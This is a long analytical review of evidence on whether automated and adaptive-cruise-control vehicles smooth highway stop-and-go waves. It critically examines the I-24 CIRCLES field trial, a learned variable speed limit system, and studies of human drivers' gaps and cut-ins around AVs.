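Electric cars might do better because their motors respond instantly and can slow the car smoothly. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared electric and combustion cars in OpenACC, a collection of European car-following tests published in 2021. They had 269 cases of an electric car using ACC to follow another vehicle and 57 of a combustion car using it. From each group, they picked the ten with the most typical speed patterns. The median electric car strayed from its cruising speed by 0.39 m/s on average, and the median combustion car by 0.66 m/s. The electric cars also followed more closely.

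The paper reports that electric cars had over 85% fewer critical safety events, but this holds only for the strictest definitions, such as being within one second of a collision at current speeds. With a limit of three seconds, electric cars had 17% more events. The one-second events were also extremely rare. If all the recordings were about the same length, they add up to roughly 6 seconds of driving in combustion cars and 4 seconds in electric ones, so I wouldn't put much weight on those figures.

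The smoother speeds are more convincing, but they don't settle whether the cars were string stable, because the study didn't test whether each car's speed varied more than its leader's. Electric power isn't sufficient for string stability, since the 2015 sedan was electric and unstable at both settings.

### Are people any better?

Neither study by Gunter and colleagues compared ACC with human drivers, so neither rules out that people amplify disturbances more. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that people amplify them less. In their experiment, 25 people drove in a line at about 39 km/h and no stop-and-go wave appeared. When they simulated a line of ACC cars using a model from Gunter and colleagues, small changes in the leader's speed grew into six bands of slow traffic. In their simulations, this kind of amplification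 raised fuel use by a factor of 2.7 to 5.

Their explanation is that people, unlike most ACC systems, don't keep a fixed time gap. Above a certain speed, many drivers leave much more room than a fixed time gap would give, and this extra room absorbs small disturbances.

The comparison is indirect because the people were real and the ACC cars were simulated. Four of the seven car models that Gunter and colleagues tested can't use ACC at 39 km/h. The absence of a wave among 25 people also doesn't show that they damp disturbances. The simulated Interstate 24 drivers are string unstable, yet at a similar speed a line of 24 of them multiplies a fluctuation by only 1.26, which would be easy to miss.

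Other experiments found the opposite. The earlier review of the Intelligent Driver Model described a 25-car line in which fluctuations grew over the first cars before levelling off. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) combined physical and virtual cars in one line and found that the human drivers amplified fluctuations, while the automated cars damped them. However, the automated cars shared information by radio, which ordinary ACC doesn't do.

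Part of the disagreement may come from the shape of the road. On a ring, one driver can gain room only if another loses it. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports an experiment on a 3.2-kilometre open road, where 25 drivers could fall back if they wanted more space. People may well create waves when they are packed together and absorb small disturbances when they have room. If so, how much an AV can help depends on how much room the drivers behind it choose to leave, and neither kind of experiment measures that in rush-hour traffic.

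### People who know they are in an experiment

The ACC tests show what happens when one automated car follows another. The only car behind the line of eight was a safety vehicle that deliberately kept a larger gap, so the test doesn't show how ordinary drivers would have responded to a 25 mph slowdown. In the ring experiments, people did follow a controlled car, but the conditions removed several of the ways drivers normally respond.

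The most obvious omission from the ring experiments is lane changing. The rings had one lane, and Stern and colleagues told drivers not to pass. Their third controller could let the gap to the car ahead reach 30 metres before it aimed for its full catching-up speed. On a busy motorway, another driver would probably move into that space. Stern and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for experiments with several lanes.

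Drivers on a test track also get their motives from instructions rather than from everyday pressures such as being late for work. These motives matter a great deal. On Tadaki and colleagues' first day, a more cautious group of drivers produced no usable waves. A team testing an AV that day might have credited it with smoothing traffic that would not have jammed anyway.

Stern and colleagues also told the drivers around their car that it would switch between human and automatic control, and told them to concentrate on driving instead of guessing which was active. A commuter stuck behind a slow car with an empty road ahead has not been told this, and may tailgate or overtake.

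Each run lasted only seven to ten minutes, to keep the drivers from getting tired. A wave could form and fade in that time, but the drivers could not learn that a certain kind of car always leaves a gap worth moving into.

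## Open roads: field trials in rush-hour traffic

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a group of universities and carmakers, used 100 AVs for a week to try to smooth rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The other drivers had no instructions and were free to change lanes.

### A week on Interstate 24

According to the project's overview paper, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the central server sent its target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller in each car overrode the factory ACC. Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues running the learned policy that Jang and colleagues had trained in simulation.

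Human drivers steered the cars. The project advertised for drivers, cleared 308 of the 702 people who replied, and trained 170 in person, enough to keep about 100 cars on the road. They drove in loops between about 6:30 and 9:30 each morning. Two-thirds followed a route of 7.2 miles (11.6 km) each way in lane 2 or 3, counting from the left, and the rest followed a route of 6.6 miles (10.6 km) each way in lane 4. The controller operated only westbound, towards Nashville, the direction in which the morning jams form.

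After complaints from test drivers, the team limited how far the policy could move the ACC's speed setting. The setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. This prevented the policy from suddenly setting a very low speed in fast traffic. But the lower limit fell as the car slowed, so the policy could still slow the car a long way in small steps.

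| November 2022 | Main fleet | Test group | Faults and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | over 80 cars on factory ACC | 5 cars on the learned policy | only default target speeds from the server; unreliable direction check |
| Tuesday 15 | none | 8 cars on the learned policy | bad weather |
| Wednesday 16 | over 80 cars on the learned policy | 10 cars | some eastbound stretches taken for westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
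| Thursday 17 | over 80 cars on the learned policy | 10 cars with a fix for the server fault | server slow or not responding |
| Friday 18 | 100 cars on the learned policy | none | none reported |

The direction fault arose because the software first assumed that a car was heading west if its latitude was increasing. In a standstill, small GPS errors could make the latitude appear to fall, and the controller switched off in the traffic it was meant for. The team replaced the rule with a map of the westbound carriageway and a vote among the last ten positions.

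Thursday's server fault matters more for the results because the policy relied on the server for warnings of slow traffic ahead. Friday was the only day the whole fleet ran the learned policy without a reported fault.

### What the cameras recorded

A 4.2-mile (6.8 km) stretch of the road has 276 cameras on tall poles. Software turned the video into about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but bridges and the joins between cameras split many journeys into separate tracks. The average track lasted 18 seconds and covered 311 metres, so most are too short to show one driver passing through a whole traffic wave. About 1% of the data points came from the project's AVs, whereas AVs made up 4% of vehicles in most of the simulations.

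Jang and colleagues analysed the data from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. For each vehicle at each moment, they measured the distance to the nearest AV ahead with its controller engaged, and sorted the results into 50-metre bins. Average speed and its variation rose steadily with distance behind an AV, and average fuel use and its variation also rose. The team estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road.

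They also looked at how widely speed and acceleration varied together, using a sample from one hour on Friday. They excluded speeds above 23 m/s (83 km/h) to concentrate on congestion, fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the remaining points, and measured its size by the determinant of its covariance matrix:

$$\det\Sigma=\sigma_v^2\,\sigma_a^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Here $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of speed and acceleration, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an AV and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

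That is a 29% difference, but the determinant exaggerates it by multiplying two variances. If the spreads of speed and acceleration shrank by the same proportion, each standard deviation was only about 8% smaller close to the AV. A real effect could plausibly be this size, since about 15 of the simulated Interstate 24 drivers fit into 300 metres at 10 m/s, and together they would make a 40-second fluctuation 16% larger. But fairly small differences between the two groups of vehicles could also produce a reduction of that size.

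### Other explanations for the pattern

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how traffic would have moved without the AVs, and they call their findings preliminary. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple before-and-after comparison, so they compared vehicles at different distances from an AV. But vehicles close behind an AV can differ from those further back for reasons unrelated to the AV.

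**Density** is probably the most important of these. Cars, including AVs, are closer together in slow traffic, so a vehicle in a jam is more likely to have an AV just ahead. Suppose the AVs have no effect and are randomly positioned, on average 1 km apart in slow traffic at 10 m/s and 3 km apart in fast traffic at 30 m/s, with half the data coming from each kind of traffic.

| Distance behind the nearest AV | Share of data from slow traffic | Mean speed | Standard deviation of speed |
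|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 75% | 15.0 m/s | 8.7 m/s |
| 500 m | 68% | 16.3 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 61% | 17.9 m/s | 9.8 m/s |

Both the mean speed and its variation rise with distance, as they did on Interstate 24, even though these AVs have no effect on the traffic. The numbers are invented, so they show only that density could produce the pattern. Excluding speeds above 23 m/s reduces this problem in the Friday comparison, but the comparison still mixes stopped traffic with traffic moving at 80 km/h.

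Time of day can mislead in the same way. When many AVs were engaged at once, more of the traffic was close behind one, so the bins nearest the AVs contain more data from those times. If traffic happened to be slower or steadier then, the AVs would seem to have caused the difference.

Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) report in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that waves on this road are usually milder in the two right-hand lanes than in the two left-hand ones. The project assigned no AVs to lane 1, so drivers there would rarely have had an AV close ahead in their own lane. If an analysis mixes lanes, the rougher traffic in lane 1 could look like an effect of being far from an AV.

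The analysis also counts only engaged AVs. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports that both factory ACC and the project's controller on a Toyota could switch off when the car ahead braked very hard or another car cut in closely. If the Nissans did the same, AVs in the roughest traffic dropped out of the count, and the data would show the drivers behind them as further from an engaged AV.

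The AVs' own slow driving complicates the fuel result. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower speeds behind AVs to the AVs slowing down to open gaps, which affects the drivers behind but is different from damping a wave. The study also measures fuel use over time, and slower cars generally burn less per second. A car that burns 1 millilitre per second at 10 m/s uses as much fuel per kilometre as one that burns 2 millilitres per second at 20 m/s. Some of the apparent saving could therefore disappear if fuel use were compared per kilometre.

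The size of the dataset doesn't remove these problems. Each 50-metre bin has over 2.5 million data points, but the tracks contain about 24 points per second, so successive points from one car are nearly identical. Six hours of traffic contain far fewer separate waves than data points.

Jang and colleagues also compared whole days, despite their own warning. Speeds clustered around two values on Tuesday, about 10 and 30 m/s, and the clusters were less distinct on Friday. But the weather was bad on Tuesday, and eight test cars were running the learned policy, so the day wasn't strictly free of AVs. The paper is also inconsistent about how much speeds varied. Friday's variance is smaller than Tuesday's in the text, but its standard deviation is larger in the caption to Friday's chart.

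The results from simulations and test tracks still make it likely that the AVs had some effect. The distance pattern is consistent with this, but it could also appear if the AVs merely slowed the drivers behind them. Monday's data might help distinguish between these explanations, because most of the same fleet was driving on factory ACC that day, but the published distance analysis covers only the last three days.

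### The reported fuel saving

The trial's best-known result is an energy saving of 15 to 20%. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a March 2025 post from Berkeley's AI research group, gives this figure for traffic "around the controlled vehicles". That wording suggests that the figure compares traffic near an AV with traffic farther away, rather than all traffic with and without AVs. If so, it has all the weaknesses just described.

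Jang and colleagues report an overall fuel saving only for simulation, not for the road, in the 2024 version of their paper. According to Ji and colleagues, the later journal version reports a 12 to 16% cut in carbon dioxide in the field, which is equivalent to the same percentage cut in fuel. If the 15 to 20% is an increase in miles per gallon, as in the team's simulation results, it equals 13 to 17% less fuel and the two ranges nearly agree, but this reading is a guess.

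*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, the summary page for the server's algorithm, reports that traffic density fell by 8% during the trial and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks, but it doesn't give the baseline for either figure. If fewer people drove to work that morning, density would have fallen even if the AVs had no effect.

Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis that separates the AVs' effect from those of lane, density and time of day. Ji and colleagues, who use data from the same cameras, list the earlier result without recalculating it.

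### One car and one wave

On the Wednesday of the trial, one of the vehicles was a Toyota RAV4 running a hand-written controller, which at every moment calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports on the car's westbound drive in lane 3 between 8:10 and 8:50 am.

One of the three kept the car below the speed from which it could still stop safely if its leader braked as hard as possible:

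$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{2b\left(h-s_0+\frac{v_\ell^2}{2b_\ell}\right)}$$

Here $h$ is the gap, $s_0$ is a safety distance, $v_\ell$ is the leader's speed, and $b$ and $b_\ell$ are the hardest braking rates of the AV and its leader. The final term is the leader's stopping distance. Another part of the controller adjusted the car's speed towards a target. The target came from the server or, without server data, from the leader's average speed over roughly one wave. The remaining part predicted the leader's braking and responded as gently as was safe.

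The safety rule provably keeps the AV from hitting the vehicle ahead, provided the AV starts at a safe distance and nobody cuts in dangerously. The proof does not cover the driver behind.

During the road tests, the radar lost track of the leader several times, as can happen on hills and curves or when the gap is too long. If the controller then assumed that the leader was still going at its last measured speed, the AV could settle into driving too slowly, which would keep the gap too long for the radar to detect the leader again and hold up everyone behind. To prevent this, the team made the controller gradually increase the assumed gap, so the AV would speed up until the radar detected the leader again.

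The cameras recorded one stop-and-go wave passing the car. The table compares the variance of speed over equal distances behind and ahead of it.

| Distance included on each side of the AV | Change in speed variance behind it |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −74% |
| 400 m | −66% |
| 600 m | −62% |
| 800 m | −46% |
| 1,000 m | −23% |
| 1,200 m | −10% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The AV and the cars just behind it drove steadily while the cars ahead stopped and started. The headline reduction of 52% compares the 400 metres behind the AV with the 1,400 metres ahead. The paper's introduction also claims a 50% reduction over the 1,400 metres behind the AV, but its table shows none over that distance. Each row of the table includes all the cars in the rows above it, so the cars furthest back must have driven much less steadily than those near the AV, or at quite a different speed.

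Assuming about 20 metres per car, the benefit extended to roughly 30 drivers behind an AV. If 3% of vehicles were AVs and they were evenly spaced, each would have about that many drivers behind it. At 1%, most drivers would be too far back to benefit.

This comparison is more convincing than the one for the whole fleet, because it follows the same wave in the same lane before and after the wave meets the AV. In lane 1, which had no AV, the wave continued through the whole stretch. But the comparison covers only one wave on one drive, and the team also drove the car on Thursday but did not report the results. More than 80 Nissans were running the learned policy on the same road that morning, some assigned to the same lane, so other AVs may have contributed.

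The driver may also have contributed, because if the controller switched off in traffic that was likely to stay below 20 mph, the driver followed its recommended speeds manually, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat.

### Speed limits set by a learned policy

An AV affects the drivers behind it whether or not they want to cooperate. The same road now has a learned policy that sets the speed limits shown to all drivers on electronic signs. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which started in March 2024 with 67 sets of signs along 17 miles (27 km) of Interstate 24.

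Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each location. It uses speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover a sensor) from two nearby roadside sensors, and the limit it has just chosen for the next location down the road. The reward penalised high limits in congestion and encouraged high limits when the road was clear and gradual slowing before a queue. In training, only 5% of simulated drivers chose to obey the signs, though drivers who obey also slow some of those behind them.

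Hand-written rules restrict what the signs can show:

- Limits can fall by at most 10 mph from one location to the next.
- The limit can't differ much from the actual speed of traffic.
- It can't exceed the legal maximum for that stretch.
- A single location can't show a higher limit than the locations on both sides of it.

The highway operators wanted speed limits they could explain to drivers, and Zhang and colleagues note that matching the limits to the traffic's speed rules out some unusual ways of damping waves. The signs therefore mainly warn drivers of slow traffic ahead.

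Over six months, signs at locations with a 70 mph maximum showed the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. This figure understates the role of the hand-written rules, because the 10 mph rule removes forbidden options before the policy chooses, and those cases don't count as interventions. In the eastbound peak, the other rules changed the limit about 13% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings on 15 mornings in June 2024. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the signs controlled by the learned policy showed 30 mph in advance 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for an older rule-based system running in the background. Both had false-warning rates under 2%. The learned policy's success rate appeared to be 98% when measured with coarser data from the roadside sensors, so those data overstated its accuracy.

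The crash results are harder to interpret. They compare the year before the first variable limits, in June 2023, with the year after.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When signs showed (or would have shown) a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| When signs showed (or would have shown) the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 |

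The total hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, apparently by adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. Dividing one change by the other gives 24%. The halving of secondary crashes is unlikely to be due to chance, although other changes on the road could have contributed. The rule-based system ran the signs for most of that year and the learned policy for only the last three and a half months, so most of any safety benefit must come from the older system.

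The warnings were accurate, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether drivers slowed down when they saw a lower limit.

### How much there is to save

Ji and colleagues estimated how much of the pollution on Interstate 24 smoother driving could avoid. They reconstructed over 500,000 journeys from camera data for 40 weekday mornings in 2024. For each one, a computer found a smoother version with the same start, finish and travel time. If $x_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the original car's position and $\delta$ is the largest extra gap allowed, the smoother car had to satisfy

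$$x_{\text{ref}}(t)-\delta\;\le\;x(t)\;\le\;x_{\text{ref}}(t)$$

It could fall back a little to absorb a wave, but it could never get ahead of where the real traffic had been.

With an extra gap of up to 160 metres, a passenger car would emit 10 to 14% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and 29 to 36% less nitrogen oxides. An extra gap of only 32 metres would still cut carbon dioxide by 6 to 11%. This is encouraging for AVs because drivers in the next lane are less likely to move into a smaller gap. Heavy trucks could save far more, about 26 to 32% with the 160-metre limit.

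These estimates make the reported saving of 15 to 20% look high. The calculation plans the smoother car's speed using the whole journey in advance, which no real controller can do, and the car still saves less than that on an average day. The drivers behind the real AVs would have had to save more with delayed information and no instructions. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Ji and colleagues used a different emissions model, and their averaged speed data leaves out some of the braking that smoothing could prevent. They also smoothed one car at a time, and several cars smoothing together could save more. Real AVs can also save fuel by making journeys slower, which the calculation doesn't allow.

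The potential saving ranged from 2.5% to 17.5%, depending on the day. It was smallest on a morning when an incident closed several lanes, because a car can't reasonably leave a gap large enough to absorb a long, deep slowdown. Wave-smoothing cars may therefore help least on the days with the worst traffic.

Ji and colleagues kept travel time fixed, so their method can't show how much delay is avoidable. Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* by modeling traffic as a fluid and searching by computer for the best speed limits. On two days on Interstate 24 with nearly identical travel times, those limits could have removed 35% of the delay on one day and 86% on the other.

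They describe these figures as upper bounds, but the search finds only a locally best solution, so a better one may exist within the model. Real drivers are likely to achieve much less. In the model, the speed that drivers aim for is

$$V=\min\left(v_{\text{free}}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{cr}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],\;u\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the density of traffic, $\rho_{\text{cr}}$ the density at which congestion begins, $v_{\text{free}}$ the speed on an empty road, $\alpha$ a constant that sets the shape of the curve, and $u$ the speed limit. Nobody in this model aims to exceed the limit, whereas Zhang and colleagues expected few drivers on the real road to comply.

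Practical rules for the speed-limit signs further reduce how much they can help. Raghavan and colleagues found that the lowest limit the signs can show makes little difference, but that the time between updates and the largest permitted step between neighbouring signs matter a lot. The existing signs already have a 10 mph cap on downward steps. At very high demand, even ideal limits hardly help, because more cars arrive than the road can carry.

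## Observation: how people drive around automated vehicles

The cameras on Interstate 24 recorded how traffic moved behind the AVs, but the published analysis didn't test whether people treated AVs differently from other cars. Most of the evidence on that question comes from driverless taxis and test cars, whose sensors record the traffic around them. These AVs steer as well as control their speed, and they drive to serve their passengers, not to smooth waves. But they tend to leave long gaps and hold steady speeds, so how people drive around them gives some idea of how people would respond to a wave-smoothing car.

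### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how people cut in front of AVs and in front of human-driven vehicles. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of short recordings published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo. They kept 25,906 clips of 9.1 seconds each from highways and main roads where the Waymo car was moving at a reasonable speed. They then used a program to find cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and in front of any other vehicle within 75 metres of it.

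The program counted a cut-in only when a moving vehicle crossed into the target's lane less than 25 metres ahead of it, with a sideways speed of at least 0.3 m/s. The lane change had to last between 0.5 and 6 seconds and end with the vehicle ahead of the target and near the middle of the lane.

| | In front of the AV | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap left to the car behind | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
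| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowdown of the car behind over the next 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

When cutting in, people left about 2 metres less in front of the AV. With more than 3,800 events, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one in front of the AV would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the AV.

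The cut-ins in front of the AV happened at higher speeds, so the difference is larger in time than in distance. The medians imply a time gap of roughly 0.6 seconds in front of the AV and 1.0 seconds in front of a human driver.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the AV because they know it won't speed up to block them. Others may have come to trust its smooth braking without thinking about it. They cite the larger speed difference, which they call a higher closing speed, as evidence of exploitation. But the car cutting in was usually faster than the AV, so the gap was growing. The AV was catching up with it in only 61 of the 706 cases.

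A simpler explanation is that many of these drivers had just overtaken a slower car. With a speed advantage of 6.9 km/h, a gap of 7.6 metres grows to 9.5 metres in one second, so moving in a little early isn't very risky. Alhuraish and colleagues checked whether speed explained the result by comparing only events in which the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h. The gaps were still 7.5 and 9.3 metres. But this check doesn't control for the speed difference between the two cars, so it doesn't rule out overtaking.

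They also acknowledge that the AV's long following gap might make room for such cut-ins, and that traffic up to 75 metres away may be denser or sparser than traffic around the AV.

Some of the measurements look unreliable too. The median smallest distance during a lane change in front of the AV was 12.1 metres, but by the paper's definitions it can't be larger than the median gap at entry, which was 7.6 metres. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's minimum, so the program may have counted many fragments of lane changes or tracking errors. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, studied 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset and warned that its inaccuracies make it better suited to developing methods than to drawing conclusions about drivers.

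The counts in the table don't show whether people cut in front of AVs more often than in front of other vehicles. Each clip has one Waymo car but may have dozens of other vehicles nearby, so we would need the number of cut-ins per target vehicle. The clips total about 65 hours, which works out to one cut-in every five or six minutes for the AV if the clips are typical of its driving.

### Following close behind

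*Automated vehicles drive safer but induce riskier behavior in human drivers in car-following scenarios* (Chu, Gao, Xu and Liu, *Communications Engineering*, October 2026) used existing AV driving data and found that AVs followed other cars more safely and smoothly than people did, according to Lott (2026) in *AVs Drive More Safely*. People behind an AV drove more slowly, which the paper counted as safer, but left shorter gaps, which it counted as riskier. It also found that the longer gaps AVs left in front of them made cut-ins more likely.

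Chu and colleagues favor the explanation that people feel comfortable following an AV more closely because it varies its speed less. Lott gives no figure for how much closer they drove, and the paper didn't look at overtaking. Drivers who dislike following an AV may pass it, leaving behind it the drivers who mind it least.

Earlier work cited by Chung and colleagues had already found, in data from Lyft's test cars, that people kept shorter and less variable time gaps behind AVs than behind human drivers. The Lyft recordings need careful treatment because an AV's sensors weren't built to study the car behind it. Li et al. (2023) extracted pairs of vehicles from the data and had to correct the noisy tracks before anyone could use them to study following behaviour.

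It is less clear whether the short gaps mean that people have changed how they drive. *Beyond behavioural change* points out that earlier studies assumed they do, although AVs and human drivers differ in other ways that could affect the gap. It tested three alternative explanations by splitting the Lyft data into subsets and by simulation, and reports that all three contributed. Steady, uniform driving by the car in front was important for producing reliably shorter gaps.

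The IDM shows how a steady leader can shorten the average time gap behind it without any change in the follower. With the Interstate 24 values, the steady time gap depends on speed:

| Speed | Time gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.64 s |
| 10 m/s | 1.44 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.40 s |

The time gap is longest at low speed because the driver's following distance always includes the 2 metres kept in standing traffic, which take longer to cover when moving slowly. Suppose the leader spends half its time at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s. The follower's average time gap is then about 1.52 seconds, ignoring the time spent changing speed. Behind a leader that holds 10 m/s, the same follower averages 1.44 seconds, 5% less. A researcher comparing the two would find closer following behind the steadier car, even though the follower's parameters were identical.

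In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang found from Waymo data that people followed automated vehicles (AVs) by the same basic mechanism as they followed human drivers, but were less sensitive when slowing down. People kept a steadier speed behind an AV, mainly because the AV's own speed was steadier, and their safety was unchanged.

This matters for stop-and-go waves because a driver can have a higher gain and still drive more smoothly. If the AV halves the fluctuation it passes back, the follower drives much more smoothly even when amplifying it by 3% instead of 1%. The weaker response shows up only when something disturbs the AV itself.

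### Experiments with a known cause

In recorded traffic, AVs usually both look and drive differently from ordinary cars, so it's hard to tell which difference people are reacting to. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah separated the two in a driving simulator, where the lead vehicle could look like an AV or an ordinary car and drive like either (*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*). They then fitted the IDM to the participants' driving. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as a shorter desired time gap and a smaller standing distance behind an AV (*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*). That would be a real change in the follower, unlike the steady-leader effect above, though the fitted parameters can also reflect behaviour that the IDM leaves out.

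Small, controlled field experiments have had mixed results. Chung and colleagues describe one in which people responded differently to an AV only if they could recognise that it was automated. In another, nine drivers followed an AV that either replayed a human driver's speeds or chose its own. The way the AV drove could steady the traffic, lower crash risk and save fuel. In a test with 18 participants, people accepted smaller gaps in front of an AV than in front of a human driver.

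If people drive differently around automated vehicles because they recognize them, they will treat a wave-smoothing car that looks like any other Nissan normally, at least until they learn to spot it by the gaps it leaves. If they are responding to how the vehicle drives, they will react to it from the first day without knowing why.

Across many such studies, people are slightly less cooperative towards AVs. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (2026) combined 24 articles with 5,778 participants and found an average difference of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.31). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical driver facing an AV is less cooperative than about 58% of drivers facing a person. More recent studies found more cooperation, perhaps because people are getting used to AVs, but the AVs and the experiments have also changed.

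The truck study by Chen and colleagues best shows how a change in traffic can look like a change in how people drive. They recruited 63 people aged 18 to 45 through invitations to university students and had them drive on a three-lane motorway in a virtual-reality headset. Each person was due to complete four drives of about eight minutes in random order, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the surrounding vehicles.

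When automated trucks made up 20% of traffic, people spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At 80%, they spent 18.1%. This time fell because people were behind a truck more often, for 48% of their following time instead of 8%, and they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind other vehicles however many trucks there were. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle didn't change, so the drop doesn't show that automated trucks make people more careful.

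Two numbers are enough to reproduce the result. If people spend 30.6% of their time behind other vehicles at short gaps, and 4.6% of their time behind trucks, the averages are

$$0.92\times 30.6\%+0.08\times 4.6\%\approx 28.5\%, \qquad 0.52\times 30.6\%+0.48\times 4.6\%\approx 18.1\%$$

I solved for these two numbers from the published averages, so their close fit isn't independent evidence, but it does show that the explanation needs only these two values.

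The longer gaps may be due more to the trucks' size than to automation, since the study compared trucks with cars. Earlier road studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that people follow trucks more closely than cars. People also tend to underestimate distances in a headset, so the absolute gaps probably wouldn't carry over to a real motorway. Differences between individual drivers accounted for 52 to 77% of the variation in the main outcomes, which is a good reason not to test a controller against one average driver.

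### Closer following with fewer rear-end crashes

As noted earlier, Waymo's driverless cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, though we might expect more of these crashes if people tailgate AVs. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often.

The two findings are compatible because a rear-end crash usually needs the car in front to slow and the driver behind to respond too late. Suppose the leader brakes at a steady rate $a$ and the follower, $s$ metres behind at the same speed, doesn't react at all. As long as the leader is still moving, they collide after

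$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2s}{a}}$$

If two cars are travelling at the same speed and the leader brakes at 4 m/s², a follower 21 metres behind who does not brake will hit it in 3.2 seconds. When the leader brakes at 2 m/s², a follower only 18 metres behind has 4.2 seconds. A distracted driver in the second case has an extra second to notice the braking, despite following more closely.

The crash rate also depends on how often the leader brakes. If an AV brakes hard half as often as a person, but each hard braking is 20% more likely to cause a crash because the follower is closer, crashes fall to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of their former rate. This happens to match the 40% reduction, but the inputs are made up for illustration. Nobody has measured both quantities for the same AVs on the same roads.

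Rear-end crashes can seem like an AV problem to someone who reads only the crash reports, which show many AVs hit from behind. Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower than that of human drivers, but its overall crash rate was 68% lower. Being rear-ended therefore made up about 1.9 times as large a share of its crashes (0.60 divided by 0.32) as it did for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues read accounts of AV crashes to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with police records for human drivers. People don't report every crash they should, so this probably understates the AVs' advantage. The comparison covers only Waymo's driverless operation, though, and a wave-smoothing car slows down with a lot of empty road ahead, which a taxi rarely has reason to do. A driver who has got used to steady driving and moved closer has less time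 to react when that happens. Designers can reduce this risk by making the AV slow very gently, but it then needs earlier warning of the wave.

### Cut-ins and the wave-smoothing gap

A cut-in takes up part of the gap that an AV needs to smooth traffic waves. How much worse this makes traffic for the drivers behind depends on how often drivers cut in.

Suppose the AV is travelling at 15 m/s with a 50-metre gap. A 5-metre-long car moves in and settles 20 metres behind the AV's old leader, about as close as an IDM driver would, which leaves the AV a 25-metre gap. To get back to 50 metres, the AV has to fall back 25 metres, perhaps by driving 2.5 m/s slower than its leader for 10 seconds. Every driver behind then has to fall back the same 25 metres, which delays each of them by 1.7 seconds. If they amplify the drop in speed, some of them brake harder than the AV did.

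The general rule is simple. Let $d$ be the distance the AV must fall back after each cut-in, $r$ the number of cut-ins per second, and $v_{\text{lane}}$ the speed of the traffic ahead. To keep its average gap constant, the AV must drive at an average speed of

$$v_{\text{AV}}=v_{\text{lane}}-r\,d$$

(This assumes that nobody in front of the AV changes out of the lane.)

| Time between cut-ins | How much slower the AV must drive |
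|---|---|
| 5.6 minutes, as in the Waymo clips | 0.07 m/s |
| 1 minute | 0.4 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 m/s |

The loss is negligible at the cut-in rate in the Waymo clips. But at one cut-in every 10 seconds, the AV is 9 km/h slower than the traffic ahead and has no time to close its gap before the next cut-in.

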